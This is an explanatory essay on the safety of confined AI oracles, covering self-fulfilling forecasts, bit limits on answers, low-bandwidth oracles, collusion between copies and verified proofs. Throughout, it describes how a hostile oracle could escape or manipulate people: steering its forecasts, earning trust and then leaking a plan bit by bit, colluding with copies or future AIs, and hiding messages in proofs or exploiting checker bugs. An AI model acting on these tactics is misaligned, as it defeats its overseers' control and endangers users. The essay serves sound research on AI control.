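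*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a much broader class of learning methods, those whose average loss eventually matches or beats that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Developers could therefore create a self-consistent forecaster unintentionally, by updating a model on new data.

### Three forecasts that would each come true

Only one forecast of the company's profit, 10.5, is self-consistent, so the oracle must give that answer to be right. Other questions have several self-consistent answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. The company's chance of success will match the forecast if the oracle announces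 10%, 80% or 90%, but 80% is unstable. If the oracle announced slightly less than 80% and then kept correcting itself, its forecasts would fall towards 10%, and if it announced slightly more, they would rise to 90%.

The oracle can therefore choose between probable failure and probable success while still forecasting accurately. The choice contains only log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A reviewer who compared the oracle's forecasts with what happened would find no errors, because companies given a 10% chance would succeed about 10% of the time.

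Rewarding the oracle for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the announcement can't affect the event, a forecaster gets the lowest average score, which is the best one, by reporting what it believes. Heitzig's formula for how the founder's chances depend on the forecast lets one calculate what happens when the announcement does affect the event.

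| Announced chance | Actual chance afterwards | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The oracle gets the best score by announcing 0% or 100%, although neither is correct. An extreme announcement makes the company's fate easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error in the forecast lowers it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, which means getting better at predicting the world as it is. The scores for 0% and 100% are also equal, so maximizing the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer the company's success to its failure. Any other goal it had, however slight, could determine which of the two it announces.

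Requiring the oracle to be self-consistent would rule out 0% and 100%, but self-consistent forecasts can be useless. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can match the outcomes it causes and still explain none of the variation in them. For example, it might give every start-up a 50% chance of success, and half of them might then succeed, but investors couldn't use the forecasts to choose which ones to fund.

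The laboratory's original question has the same weakness. Suppose that 20 of the 32 compounds would each work if the chemists spent the whole month on it. If the chemists ask which compound will succeed, the AI can name any of the 20. They will make only that compound, so the answer will come true. That gives the AI log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of discretion out of a possible 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question most dangerous when the AI can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one just by naming it.

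### Answering with a set of numbers

Heitzig's solution takes away the oracle's choice. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set it reports.

The reaction function now has to take sets as inputs, so let *f*(*C*) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set *C*. The empty set, ∅, stands for declining to answer, so *f*(∅) is the probability of success without a forecast, which is 40% in the start-up example.

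A simple rule would require *f*(*C*) to lie in *C*, so that the announced set includes what actually happens. But the oracle could still report the set containing only 10% or the set containing only 90%, which leaves it with the original choice. It could also report the full range from 0% to 100%, which can't be wrong but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig therefore adds a stricter condition. Someone who hears a set may decide to believe only part of it. An investor who hears "between 10% and 40%" might act as if the oracle had said "10%". The answer should still hold if everyone adopts the same narrower reading, and it shouldn't include any number that no reading would bring about. In symbols, the set must satisfy

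*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

The right-hand side collects the reactions to every possible narrowing *C*′ of the answer, including the empty one. The oracle has to report the smallest set that meets this condition, meaning the one contained in every other such set.

The gas example shows how to build this set. With no forecast, the chemists don't install the extractor and the risk is 30%, so the set must include 30%. If they hear "30%", they install the extractor and the risk falls to 1%, so the set must also include 1%. If they hear only "1%", they don't install it and the risk is 30%. Suppose that if they hear "1% or 30%", they install it as a precaution, which makes the risk 1%. Each of these forecasts leads to a number already in the set, so the answer is "1% or 30%", which is correct even though no single number was.

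### Why a smallest set always exists

Heitzig proves that the smallest set exists for any reaction function, even if people react suddenly. If *F*(*C*) is the set of all reactions to *C* and its narrowings, the condition is *F*(*C*) = *C*. When *C* grows, it has more narrowings, so *F*(*C*) grows or stays the same. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any rule with this property has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged.

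To prove this, let *L* be the part shared by all sets *C* for which *F*(*C*) fits inside *C*. Since *L* fits inside each of these sets, *F*(*L*) does too, so *F*(*L*) fits inside *L*. Applying *F* again shows that *F*(*F*(*L*)) fits inside *F*(*L*), so *F*(*L*) is also one of these sets. *L* therefore fits inside *F*(*L*), and the two are equal. Any other set that *F* leaves unchanged is also one of these sets, so it contains *L*.

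The answer always contains the baseline *f*(∅), so it is never empty. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the answer contains only one number, the event's ordinary probability.

For the start-up, the oracle begins with the baseline of 40%. The founder's chance after hearing "40%" is about 31%, so the oracle adds 31% to the set. The chance is 23% after hearing "31%" and 27% after hearing "31% or 40%", so it adds those too. The process continues down to 10%. The final answer includes everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because no reading of an answer built up from the 40% baseline raises the founder's chance that high.

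A set with scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may only report unbroken intervals. Under two assumptions, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent number that an oracle would reach by announcing the baseline and repeatedly correcting itself. The first assumption is that the reaction to a single announced number is continuous and never falls when that number rises. The second is that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. For the company whose profit would have been 6, the oracle would answer "between 6 and 10.5".

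These assumptions exclude many real cases. Traffic forecasts and safety warnings break the rule that an event's probability never falls as the forecast rises, because a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Heitzig's own start-up example breaks the rule about ranges, because the founder finds ambiguity unsettling, which pulls her chances towards 40%. The general existence theorem still covers both cases, but the answer may not be an interval.

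### The influence that remains

Heitzig argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so he doesn't try to stop it from influencing them. He argues that the danger is in letting the oracle choose among several answers that would each prove correct if given.

The remaining influence can be large. By his formula, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, but only about 22% if it reports the smallest set. She would have been better off not asking, even though the oracle doesn't control this effect.

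Heitzig also describes a more even-handed rule, under which the oracle reports the smallest set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the start-up, that set is the range from 10% to 90%. After hearing it, the founder has about a 41% chance, almost the same as if she hadn't asked, but she has learned very little. The designers must choose between the two rules, and in this example their choice nearly doubles or halves the company's chances.

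The oracle's answer can also depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the founder's reactions did satisfy the assumptions for the interval result. The oracle would then report "between 10% and 79%" if the baseline were 79%, but "between 81% and 90%" if it were 81%. A small error in estimating what would happen without a forecast could therefore turn a discouraging answer into an encouraging one.

In Heitzig's proposal, a model trained only for accuracy estimates how people would react to each possible answer, and a separate search procedure applies the rule. But people react only to the answer the oracle gives, so nobody can directly check the model's estimates for the others. Heitzig leaves open how to make these estimates reliable. If the model had a goal of its own, it could change the oracle's answer by misreporting how the founder would respond to announcements that nobody will make.

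## How much does it help to shorten the answers?

An oracle's operators may be unable to check its motives or estimates, but they can decide how many different answers it may give. *Thinking inside the box* describes an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The table gives the maximum for other formats the laboratory could use.

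| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 |
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | 1.6 |
| The best of 32 compounds | 32 | 5 |
| A probability from 0.000 to 1.000 | 1,001 | 10 |
| The best three compounds, in order | 29,760 | 14.9 |
| All 32 compounds, in order | 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 117.7 |
| A 200-word reply in ordinary English | about 10³⁶¹ | about 1,200 |

Nobody can list every possible 200-word reply, so the last row needs an estimate of how hard it is to predict each character of English from the ones before it. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put this at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses 1 bit as a working figure. Two hundred words are about 1,200 characters, including spaces, so they carry about 1,200 bits.

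Language models, which calculate a probability for each next token, give similar figures. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average equivalent to 3.7 bits per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, since a token is three or four characters long. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites an older model that averaged 4.55 bits per word, or 910 bits for 200 words. Other methods have given higher figures. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists one of 1.77 bits per character, which would put the reply at about 2,100 bits.

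These estimates describe people writing normally. An AI that wrote gibberish could use any sequence of letters and spaces, at 4.75 bits per character, and fit 5,700 bits into the same 1,200 characters. A filter that only counted characters would let all of it through. A fixed vocabulary sets a firmer limit. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* also considers Simplified Technical English, a controlled language for maintenance manuals, and puts its vocabulary at 875 words. Two hundred of those words can carry at most about 1,950 bits, whatever order the AI puts them in.

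The 20 word pairs in the AI's explanation carried only 20 bits because they left the advice unchanged. The 1,200 bits also cover the advice itself and the reasons for it.

The laboratory could give up some of these bits and lose almost nothing. The chemists would probably do the same thing whether the AI put a compound's chance of success at 0.734 or 0.736. They also couldn't check the last digit, because measuring the success rate to within about 0.001 would take nearly 200,000 repeats of the synthesis. So the AI could use that digit as a signal with almost no risk. Rounding to the nearest tenth leaves 11 possible answers and cuts each answer from 10 bits to 3.5.

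### What a limit on bits guarantees

If an answer can carry at most *k* bits, the AI chooses among at most 2^*k* outputs, provided the container blocks every other channel, including the timing of the answer. The chemists can therefore examine every possible answer before they ask the question. For each of the 32 compounds, they can work through the synthesis, decide what they would do if the AI named it, and strike it off the list if it looks dangerous.

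Each extra bit in an answer doubles the number of possible replies to review. If a safety review takes one working day per compound, reviewing 32 compounds takes about six weeks and reviewing 1,024 takes about four years, while reviewing 10³⁶¹ replies would be impossible.

The limit also restricts how much worse a malicious answer can be than a random one. Suppose the chemists make whichever compound appears on the screen. If the number came from a fair 32-sided die, it would match the AI's choice one time in 32. On average, the die would therefore cause at least 1/32 of the harm the AI would, so the AI can cause at most 32 times as much harm as the die. With *k* bits, it can cause at most 2^*k* times as much. This holds whatever the AI's goal or intelligence, as long as the chemists would treat the random number just as they treat the AI's.

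Research on leaks of secret data has a more general version. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes an attacker with a gain function, which gives each guess a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the secret. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) measures a leak by dividing the attacker's expected gain after seeing the output by the expected gain before, then taking log₂ of the result.

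*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a "miracle" theorem, which shows that a certain measure of a channel's capacity limits how much seeing the output can multiply an attacker's expected gain, whatever the gain function. A channel with 32 possible outputs has a capacity of at most 5 bits by this measure, so seeing the output can multiply the expected gain by at most 32.

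This guarantee is very useful if a random answer would almost always be harmless. Suppose each compound left on the list after the safety review has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so a random choice carries the same risk. A malicious AI that can spot any danger the reviewers missed will name a dangerous compound whenever the list contains one, which is about 3% of the time for 32 compounds and about 64% for 1,024.

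The guarantee is useless if the chemists already know that the list may well contain a dangerous compound. If compound 19 gives off a poisonous gas and the other 31 are harmless, a random choice is dangerous one time in 32. The guarantee only limits the risk from the AI's answer to 32 times that, which is 100%.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke turn short answers into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. They are deliberately pessimistic and assume that the oracle is as intelligent as possible and that its main goal is to escape.

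They describe the oracle's situation as a simple decision process. Someone asks a question, and the oracle chooses an output from the set {*o*₁, *o*₂, ..., *o*ₙ, *e*}. The outputs *o*₁ to *o*ₙ end the episode with the oracle still confined. The output *e* eventually gets it released, for instance by persuading somebody to let it out. Only escape brings the highest possible reward, so a sufficiently intelligent oracle will always choose *e*.

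The low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list *L* of permitted answers, and the designers leave out *e*, the answer that would let it escape. The oracle would still prefer to escape, but no permitted answer allows that, so its next best option is to earn the reward for a good answer. At the extreme, it answers a single question with "yes" or "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that either word would get it released.

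Their example of a reward uses a list of companies. The oracle names the one whose shares it expects to do best over the next week, and its reward is

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r*(*o*) is the position in which the chosen company finishes. With 32 companies, naming the winner earns 1, naming the runner-up earns 30/31, and naming the worst earns 0.

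The laboratory can't use this formula directly because it would have to make all 32 compounds to rank them. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar case, in which a funder wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed. They suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The chemists could do the same, but they can make only one compound a month, so each answer would take them two months instead of one.

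The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

The model is about escape and hardly covers other kinds of harm. In it, every output except *e* leads to the same uneventful end. A list that includes compound 19 passes the test because poisoning a chemist doesn't release the AI. To protect the chemists as well as contain the AI, the designers would have to identify and remove every answer that leads to serious harm of any kind.

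### How long is the shortest dangerous message?

A fixed list suits questions like the laboratory's, but a designer may want an oracle that can give more general answers. For such an oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permitting only messages shorter than *K*. They don't explain how to make the estimate, but they accept that designers who are unsure of it may have to allow far fewer answers than they would like.

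Experiments can set an upper limit on *K*, but not a lower one. If somebody manipulates a reader with a 200-word message, 200 words are enough, but if a hundred people try with 20 words and fail, a more capable writer might still succeed. In persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message could shift people's political opinions, so the shortest message with that modest effect is about 1,200 bits or less. The experiments didn't test what a far more capable system could do with 100 bits.

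*K* also depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless if the chemists have asked whether compound 7 is blue, but it could kill somebody if they have asked whether they can safely make compound 19 without the extractor. One bit is enough to do serious harm in that case, so a limit on length wouldn't protect them unless it prevented the AI from answering at all.

A short message can also refer to something much longer. Suppose the AI may write any 20 letters and digits instead of choosing from the list. Those characters can carry about 103 bits, less than a tenth of the information in a 200-word reply. But they are enough for the formula of a substance nobody in the laboratory has thought about, or the address of a long web page of instructions. The message can be short because the chemists already know how to read a formula and look up a web page.

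It is therefore safer to permit only answers that people have examined than to permit any answer up to a maximum length. The chemists can examine 32 compounds, but not everything the AI could write in 20 characters. This approach works only for questions whose possible answers people can list in advance.

### When announcing an answer changes which answer is best

People read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, so its answers can be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose answers don't depend on what the oracle says, such as which of the 32 compounds has the highest melting point.

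They also allow questions that are "top answer preserving". The announcement may change the results, as long as the best answer stays the same. To state this precisely, they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list *L*, which means that the oracle announces nothing. The question is top answer preserving if

argmax *E*(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax *E*(*R*(*o*′)),

where *E* is the expected value, *o* is what the oracle announces, and argmax picks out the answer *o*′ on the list with the highest expected reward. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent. The right side is the answer that scores best once people hear it and react.

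Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 10%, 8% and 3% over the week if the oracle said nothing. If a recommendation adds 1 percentage point, naming the second company raises its gain only to 9%, still below the first company's 10%. The first company is the best answer with or without the announcement, so the question meets the condition. If a recommendation adds 5 points, naming the second company raises its gain to 13%, above the first company's 10%. Naming the first company would also be correct, so the oracle can choose which of the two wins.

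The condition fails most easily when the candidates are close, because even a small effect can then change their order. People also have the most reason to consult an oracle in these cases. The person asking can't measure the gap in advance, since that would require knowing how well each candidate would do.

The laboratory's question about which compound to make first clearly fails the condition, because the laboratory puts effort only into the compound that the AI names. It could come closer to meeting the condition by following the random-comparison method and having someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer make both compounds, since that person wouldn't know which one to try harder with.

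### One bit about the fact that matters most

Even a perfect limit on bits would not directly limit harm, which is what people care about. Schroeder de Witt argues that a service that can reason may use even a single bit to reveal the most damaging fact in a customer's file. He separates an information-theoretic guarantee, which limits how many bits somebody can recover, from a harm-theoretic guarantee, which limits the worst damage that can result. Designers often prove the first and treat it as if it were the second.

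The service's owner can work out which fact the bit refers to because some choices stand out to anyone with the same knowledge of the world. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. Two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station. Similarly, a service and an owner who both know that lenders care about defaults might both take the bit to be about default without having discussed it. The service then uses none of the channel's capacity to specify which fact the bit is about.

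Schroeder de Witt sees a new danger in this, though he accepts that it is in one sense data compression, which Lampson's approach already allows for. He says that a strategic sender will keep whatever information does the most damage when it compresses a message.

Limiting capacity still reduces harm if any of his three conditions holds, but each is harder to rely on with an AI than with a billing program. Designers can't easily establish that the sender isn't strategic, because nobody has a complete description of what an AI that learned its behaviour will do. They also can't assume that two AI systems lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models tended to converge on the same conventions in coordination games.

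The remaining condition is that the channel's capacity be smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. If half of all customers have a certain diagnosis, learning whether one of them has it takes 1 bit. If 1 in 100 has it, the answer carries 0.08 bits on average, so the capacity would have to be below that. Flipping a third of the signals at random would reduce the capacity of a one-bit channel to about that level.

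This argument and the "miracle" theorem can both be right, because the theorem limits the factor by which an answer can increase an attacker's expected gain. A one-bit answer can at most double that gain, whichever fact the service picks. If the attacker could already guess the diagnosis correctly half the time, doubling that means guessing it correctly every time.

The theorem also assumes that a wrong guess never harms the attacker. A blackmailer who would go to prison for accusing the wrong person may do nothing without the bit but a lot of damage with it, so the bit can more than double the actual harm.

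Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that information-flow researchers already judge leaks by their value to an attacker. But he says their models fix in advance what the attacker wants, while strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact. That is a good reason to distrust a leak estimate based on one assumed target, but a weaker objection to the theorem, which covers every possible target.

### A reader who isn't part of the plan

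Schroeder de Witt's argument is about two cooperating parties, the service and its owner. The chemists don't want to harm themselves and aren't looking for a signal in the AI's answer.

This makes the AI's position worse in one way. A service with an accomplice can use its bit to convey any fact in the file. If the chemists ask the AI whether compound 7 is stable, they will take "yes" to mean that it is, and the AI can't use the word to tell them anything else. It can affect only the decisions that the chemists base on the answer.

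The AI's position is better in other ways. It and the chemists don't need a Schelling point, because the question defines what each answer means. A lack of shared knowledge therefore doesn't protect the chemists, though it might protect the customer. Reducing the capacity doesn't help the chemists much either. If they want to know which of two compounds to make, an answer with less than one bit can't reliably identify it, so they would lose the help they asked for. They would have to rely on the AI not being strategic, and they confined it because they couldn't be sure of that.

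His conclusion about stakes therefore applies to the laboratory, although his mechanism doesn't. But the chemists can defend themselves in a way his customer can't, by discounting what the AI tells them. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) models this situation. A sender with only *k* different messages tries to influence a reader who has interests of its own. The sender commits in advance to a rule that determines which message it sends in each situation. The reader knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from every message.

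Even so, a single bit can be enough to manipulate the reader. Suppose that 30% of candidate compounds are good, and that the chemists make a compound only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The AI's goal is to get them to make as many as possible. It answers "yes" for every good compound and for three-sevenths of the bad ones, which make up another 30% of the candidates. Half of the compounds that get a "yes" are good, so the chemists make all of these, or 60% of the candidates. An honest adviser would have recommended only 30%. If the chemists lose as much from a bad compound as they gain from a good one, they end up no better off on average than if they had made none.

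In this model, longer answers wouldn't help the AI, because it never needs to produce more different beliefs in the reader than the reader has possible actions. If the chemists can only make a compound or reject it, two possible messages serve the AI as well as a million, and if they have to choose one of 32 compounds, 32 messages are enough. Shortening the answers until there is one possible message per action therefore doesn't weaken a manipulative AI, and shortening them further makes them less useful to the chemists.

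Unlike the reader in the model, real readers don't know the AI's rule, so an AI they trusted could mislead them far more often. They are also open to flattery, alarm and long lists of facts, which the model leaves out. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI to the length and pace of human debaters, it lost its lead over the best of them. A one-word answer removes those methods almost completely, so the AI has to rely on whatever trust it has already earned.

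Yudkowsky's unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* gives an example of a one-bit answer with enormous stakes. Alice proposes asking a sealed AI which of two policies would better get humanity past the dangers of AI, assuming that it couldn't coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob replies that it could, so it might choose whichever policy was more likely to end with a hostile AI in power. If Bob is right, an oracle that has no accomplice today could still get help from an AI that somebody builds later, partly because of the oracle's answer.

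### Could yes-or-no answers spell out a plan?

There is also a general argument, sketched as a short proof, that even an oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" could be dangerous. Suppose the oracle has a goal of its own and knows a procedure that would achieve it. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. The oracle answers every question correctly until people trust it completely. It then gives them the string one digit at a time by answering questions such as "Is the first digit a 1?" People carry out the procedure without understanding what it will do.

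An oracle limited to yes-or-no answers can eventually express any message by encoding it in a series of answers, though this is equally true of a harmless oracle. The time it needs depends on how often it answers. A 200-word plan needs about 1,200 answers, which would take a century at one answer a month and twenty minutes at one a second.

The danger comes from the other premises. The oracle has to want something that depends on answers it will give much later. An oracle that cared only about its reward for the current question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke require, would have no reason to spend years building trust. The sketch assumes a long-term goal without explaining how training would produce it. A partial reply is that many goals would give an oracle a reason to gain influence. For example, an oracle that wanted to answer as many questions correctly as possible would benefit from more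 computing power or easier questions.

People would also have to request the unknown procedure digit by digit. The chemists would have no reason to do this and could easily refuse. A malicious user might do it deliberately to get a program for seizing power. This is a real weakness of the format, but the harmful intention comes from the user, and the oracle only has to comply.

In a more realistic version, the oracle would steer people through ordinary questions, each leading to the next. The encoding argument no longer supports this version, because the oracle can't choose the questions and people may stop, change the subject or ask somebody else.

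Finally, people have to act on the result without checking it. This seems implausible if they receive a procedure as a string of digits, but much more plausible if they receive one recommendation at a time from a source that has been right for years.

Checking the AI's answer automatically would remove the need to trust it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice suggests that people choose a mathematical statement in advance and have the AI try to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A separate verifier checks the proof and outputs only a 0 or a 1, after which thermite destroys the verifier. If the verifier works, the AI can't produce a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can still produce a 0 by withholding a proof it has found, so it controls up to one bit of the output. Bob accepts that this might be safe, but he can't think of a theorem whose proof would do much to protect the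 world from AI.

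## How much does it help to restrict the questions?

The 5-bit limit applies to each answer separately, and the laboratory asks a new question every month. If an oracle gives *n* answers of at most *k* bits each, it can convey up to *nk* bits in total. Twelve monthly answers can therefore convey up to 60 bits, and 26 are enough to convey a 128-bit encryption key. The *nk* limit holds even if the chemists choose each question based on earlier answers, provided the AI has no other way to affect what they ask.

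The guarantee about harm also weakens as the AI gives more answers. A malicious AI that names one compound can do at most 32 times as much harm as picking a compound at random would do on average. With two answers the factor is 32 × 32, or 1,024, and with four it is over a million.

A designer who wants a firm guarantee therefore has to set a total number of bits first, then divide it among the questions. Twenty bits are enough for four compounds or 20 yes-or-no answers. After that the laboratory has to stop asking, and switching to a similar AI doesn't restart the count if the two might have the same aims.

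The total amount of information an AI gives out matters even if nobody combines its answers. A chatbot that gave each person only one "yes" or "no" would still give out a million bits to a million people. If they all asked it whether to vote, its answers might change the result of an election.

### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Suppose compounds 4 and 23 are harmless on their own, but their vapours react if somebody stores them in the same cupboard. Reviewers who examined each of the 32 compounds separately would approve both. To catch the problem, they would have to check all 496 pairs, which would take about two years at one pair per working day. Checking all 4,960 groups of three at the same rate would take about twenty years.

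Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a version of this problem with two oracles. The designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. In the laboratory, the chemists might sort 1,024 compounds into 32 families of 32, then have Oracle A name the best family and Oracle B name the best compound in it.

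If the chemists can judge the answers only once they have both, the oracles can collude. Together they choose among 1,024 messages, although the designers thought only 32 were safe. If one of those messages would get both oracles released, each may do better by supplying its half of that message than by answering correctly.

Checking the first half before asking for the second removes this opportunity. The chemists run Oracle A, check the family it names, reward it and shut it down before they start Oracle B. Oracle A's reward depends entirely on whether it named the right family, so it would lose reward by naming a different one to set up a dangerous message. Oracle B then chooses among 32 compounds in a family it had no part in choosing.

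It is hard to find halves that people can check. The chemists could make a few compounds from the named family and a few from a random one, but that would only show which family is better on average, and the best compound might still be in another. Some answers can't be checked in parts, such as a password, because the first half doesn't open anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle break down into small questions, each with an answer that people can verify before they ask the next.

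### Resetting the AI after each answer

An oracle with a memory could spread a plan over months. It could learn which arguments each chemist responds to and keep track of what it had persuaded them to do. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle to its original state after every answer. The chemists would then have to explain their equipment and past failures again each time. Showing the AI a notebook of its old explanations would undo part of the reset.

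A reset erases what the AI has learned but doesn't change its goals, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also want its rewards to end with each answer. Armstrong (2019) assumed rewards of this kind in *Contest*, where he offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. The oracle runs once, gets its whole reward by the end of a fixed period, and receives no other question before then. Entrants had to say how long the period would last and how to score the answer by then, which ruled out questions whose answers take decades to judge.

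Both measures fail if the AI values the success of similar systems. Suppose an honest answer earns it 1 point, while a deceptive answer earns it no points but helps a later copy escape and collect 100. An AI that is indifferent to its copies will answer honestly. But if it values a copy's points even 2% as much as its own, deception is worth 2 points to it, so it will deceive. The copies can coordinate without remembering a plan, because each can work out what the others would do by considering what it would do in their place.

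Testing may not reveal which kind of AI the laboratory has. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's contest compared a system that cares about its copies' rewards as much as its own with one that cares only about its own. Developers could hardly tell the two apart by watching only their behavior in training.

### Problems, predictions and people

The chemists can also restrict what they ask about. If they ask which compound has the highest melting point, they can check the answer by measuring it. But advice on how to win over a reluctant funder is a way to influence somebody, and the chemists may never find out whose interests it served. A laboratory that asks only about chemistry can also keep all information about its staff out of the AI's data, which makes it harder for the AI to tailor an answer to them.

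An answer on a technical subject can still be dangerous, as with the poisonous gas from compound 19, but the people reading it are more likely to know how to test it.

Asking the AI to solve a problem is usually safer than asking it for a prediction. "Find a way to make compound 7 in under five steps" is a problem, and whether a given method works doesn't depend on what anyone expects. "Will we make compound 7 this year?" asks for a prediction, and the answer could be self-fulfilling. But problems often have several solutions, and the AI can choose which one to give. If 40 methods would work, that choice gives it 5.3 bits of discretion.

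Predictions have another flaw, which won the forum user cousin_it $150 in the contest. Suppose the chemists ask each week for a prediction of next week's laboratory report, and each report quotes the oracle's prediction of the following one. Text can then travel back along the chain from a time far beyond any single forecast. A hostile AI built years later could put a message into the chain and influence people before it existed. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) calls this the "bucket chain" flaw and says it arises when the periods covered by different oracles' predictions overlap.

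In the contest discussion, cousin_it suggested using only short-range oracles and never using one within the range of another's prediction. He pointed out that everybody in the world would have to follow this rule and people would be tempted to bend it to see further ahead. The scenario is speculative because it assumes oracles that can predict the exact text of documents nobody has written yet.

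The laboratory could also publish its questions in advance. If the chemists commit in January to twelve questions for the year, the AI's answer in February can't lead them to ask a particular question in March. The AI can still convey up to 60 bits, but it can't influence which questions those bits will answer. Outsiders also have time to object to a dangerous question. The drawbacks are serious, however, because the best question for March often depends on what happened in February, and rivals can read the list too.

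An exchange in the comments on the contest results illustrates why people, and not the oracle, should write the list. One commenter wanted to ask the oracle which question would have the most influential answer. Another person, writing as the oracle, replied with a question about how to make a swarm of deadly nanobots from common household items.

### Answers that a program can check

The laboratory can accept some answers without trusting the AI, because a simple program can check them. Suppose it asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number in increasing order. Finding them may be extremely hard, but a program can quickly multiply them and confirm that each is prime. Only one list passes, so the AI has no choice about what to write. If any answer must come at a fixed time, the AI can choose only whether to answer, so it can send at most 1 bit of information.

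One contest entry proposed using an oracle to recover forgotten passwords for Bitcoin wallets. Software would copy the password straight into the wallet, so no human would read the AI's output. The owners would pay a share of the recovered money to AI safety research. Armstrong accepted the entry as in the spirit of a low-bandwidth oracle, even though the AI could output any password.

Most checkable problems have more than one correct answer. If *N* answers would pass the check, the AI can convey up to log₂ *N* bits of information by choosing among them. A mathematical proof with 20 steps that can come in any order has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ versions, so the choice of order can convey about 61 bits. Another contest entrant assumed that a correct proof in a formal language couldn't contain a hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily write one that did by adding unnecessary steps and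 intermediate results, and that it would be hard for anyone to tell which ones the proof needed.

The checking program also has to be free of mistakes that the AI could exploit. In a LessWrong debate about such programs, one participant estimated that very good code has about one error in every 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 500-line checker would have about a 5% chance of containing an error. Most errors wouldn't let a false proof through, but a capable AI would search for one that did.

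Finally, a check guarantees only the property it tests. A program can confirm that a proposed chemical reaction accounts for every atom, but that doesn't show that the reaction works or is safe.

### Asking for the first valid proof

The laboratory could take away the AI's choice among *N* proofs by accepting only the first valid proof in a fixed order, with shorter proofs first and proofs of equal length in alphabetical order. The AI could then decide only whether to answer.

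But somebody has to confirm that no earlier proof exists. A computer can check a proof of 100 binary digits almost instantly, but more than 10³⁰ shorter strings come before it, and testing a billion of them per second would take over 30 trillion years. Real proofs are much longer than 100 digits.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to get around this by using a new AI for each question. He imagined that each AI is hostile but cares more about avoiding destruction than about harming people. The AI submits a proof to a filter, which tells people only whether the proof is valid, always after exactly ten minutes. People spare the AI if the proof is valid and destroy it if it isn't.

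The questioners first ask for a proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on until an AI succeeds, say at 500 digits. Next they ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the AIs find none, they ask for one beginning with 1. They then do the same for each of the other 499 digits. After about 1,000 questions they have the whole proof, which should be the first, in numerical order, of the 500-digit proofs the AIs could find.

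Christiano also described a much faster version that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The first 40 or so find the right length by halving the range of possibilities each time. People then add random tests, each of which rules out half of all possible proofs. If 1,024 valid proofs exist, about ten tests will eliminate all but one. The remaining questions establish how many tests to use. The last AI submits the whole proof and has no choice about which one, since only one can pass.

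Like the verifier in Yudkowsky's dialogue, the filter rules out a false "yes", but nobody can check a "no". Suppose every AI withholds its proofs until it can submit the one that contains a harmful message. The filter will accept that proof, and people will believe it was the first. The AIs can therefore choose any of the *N* valid proofs, even though most of the AIs give only a single yes or no.

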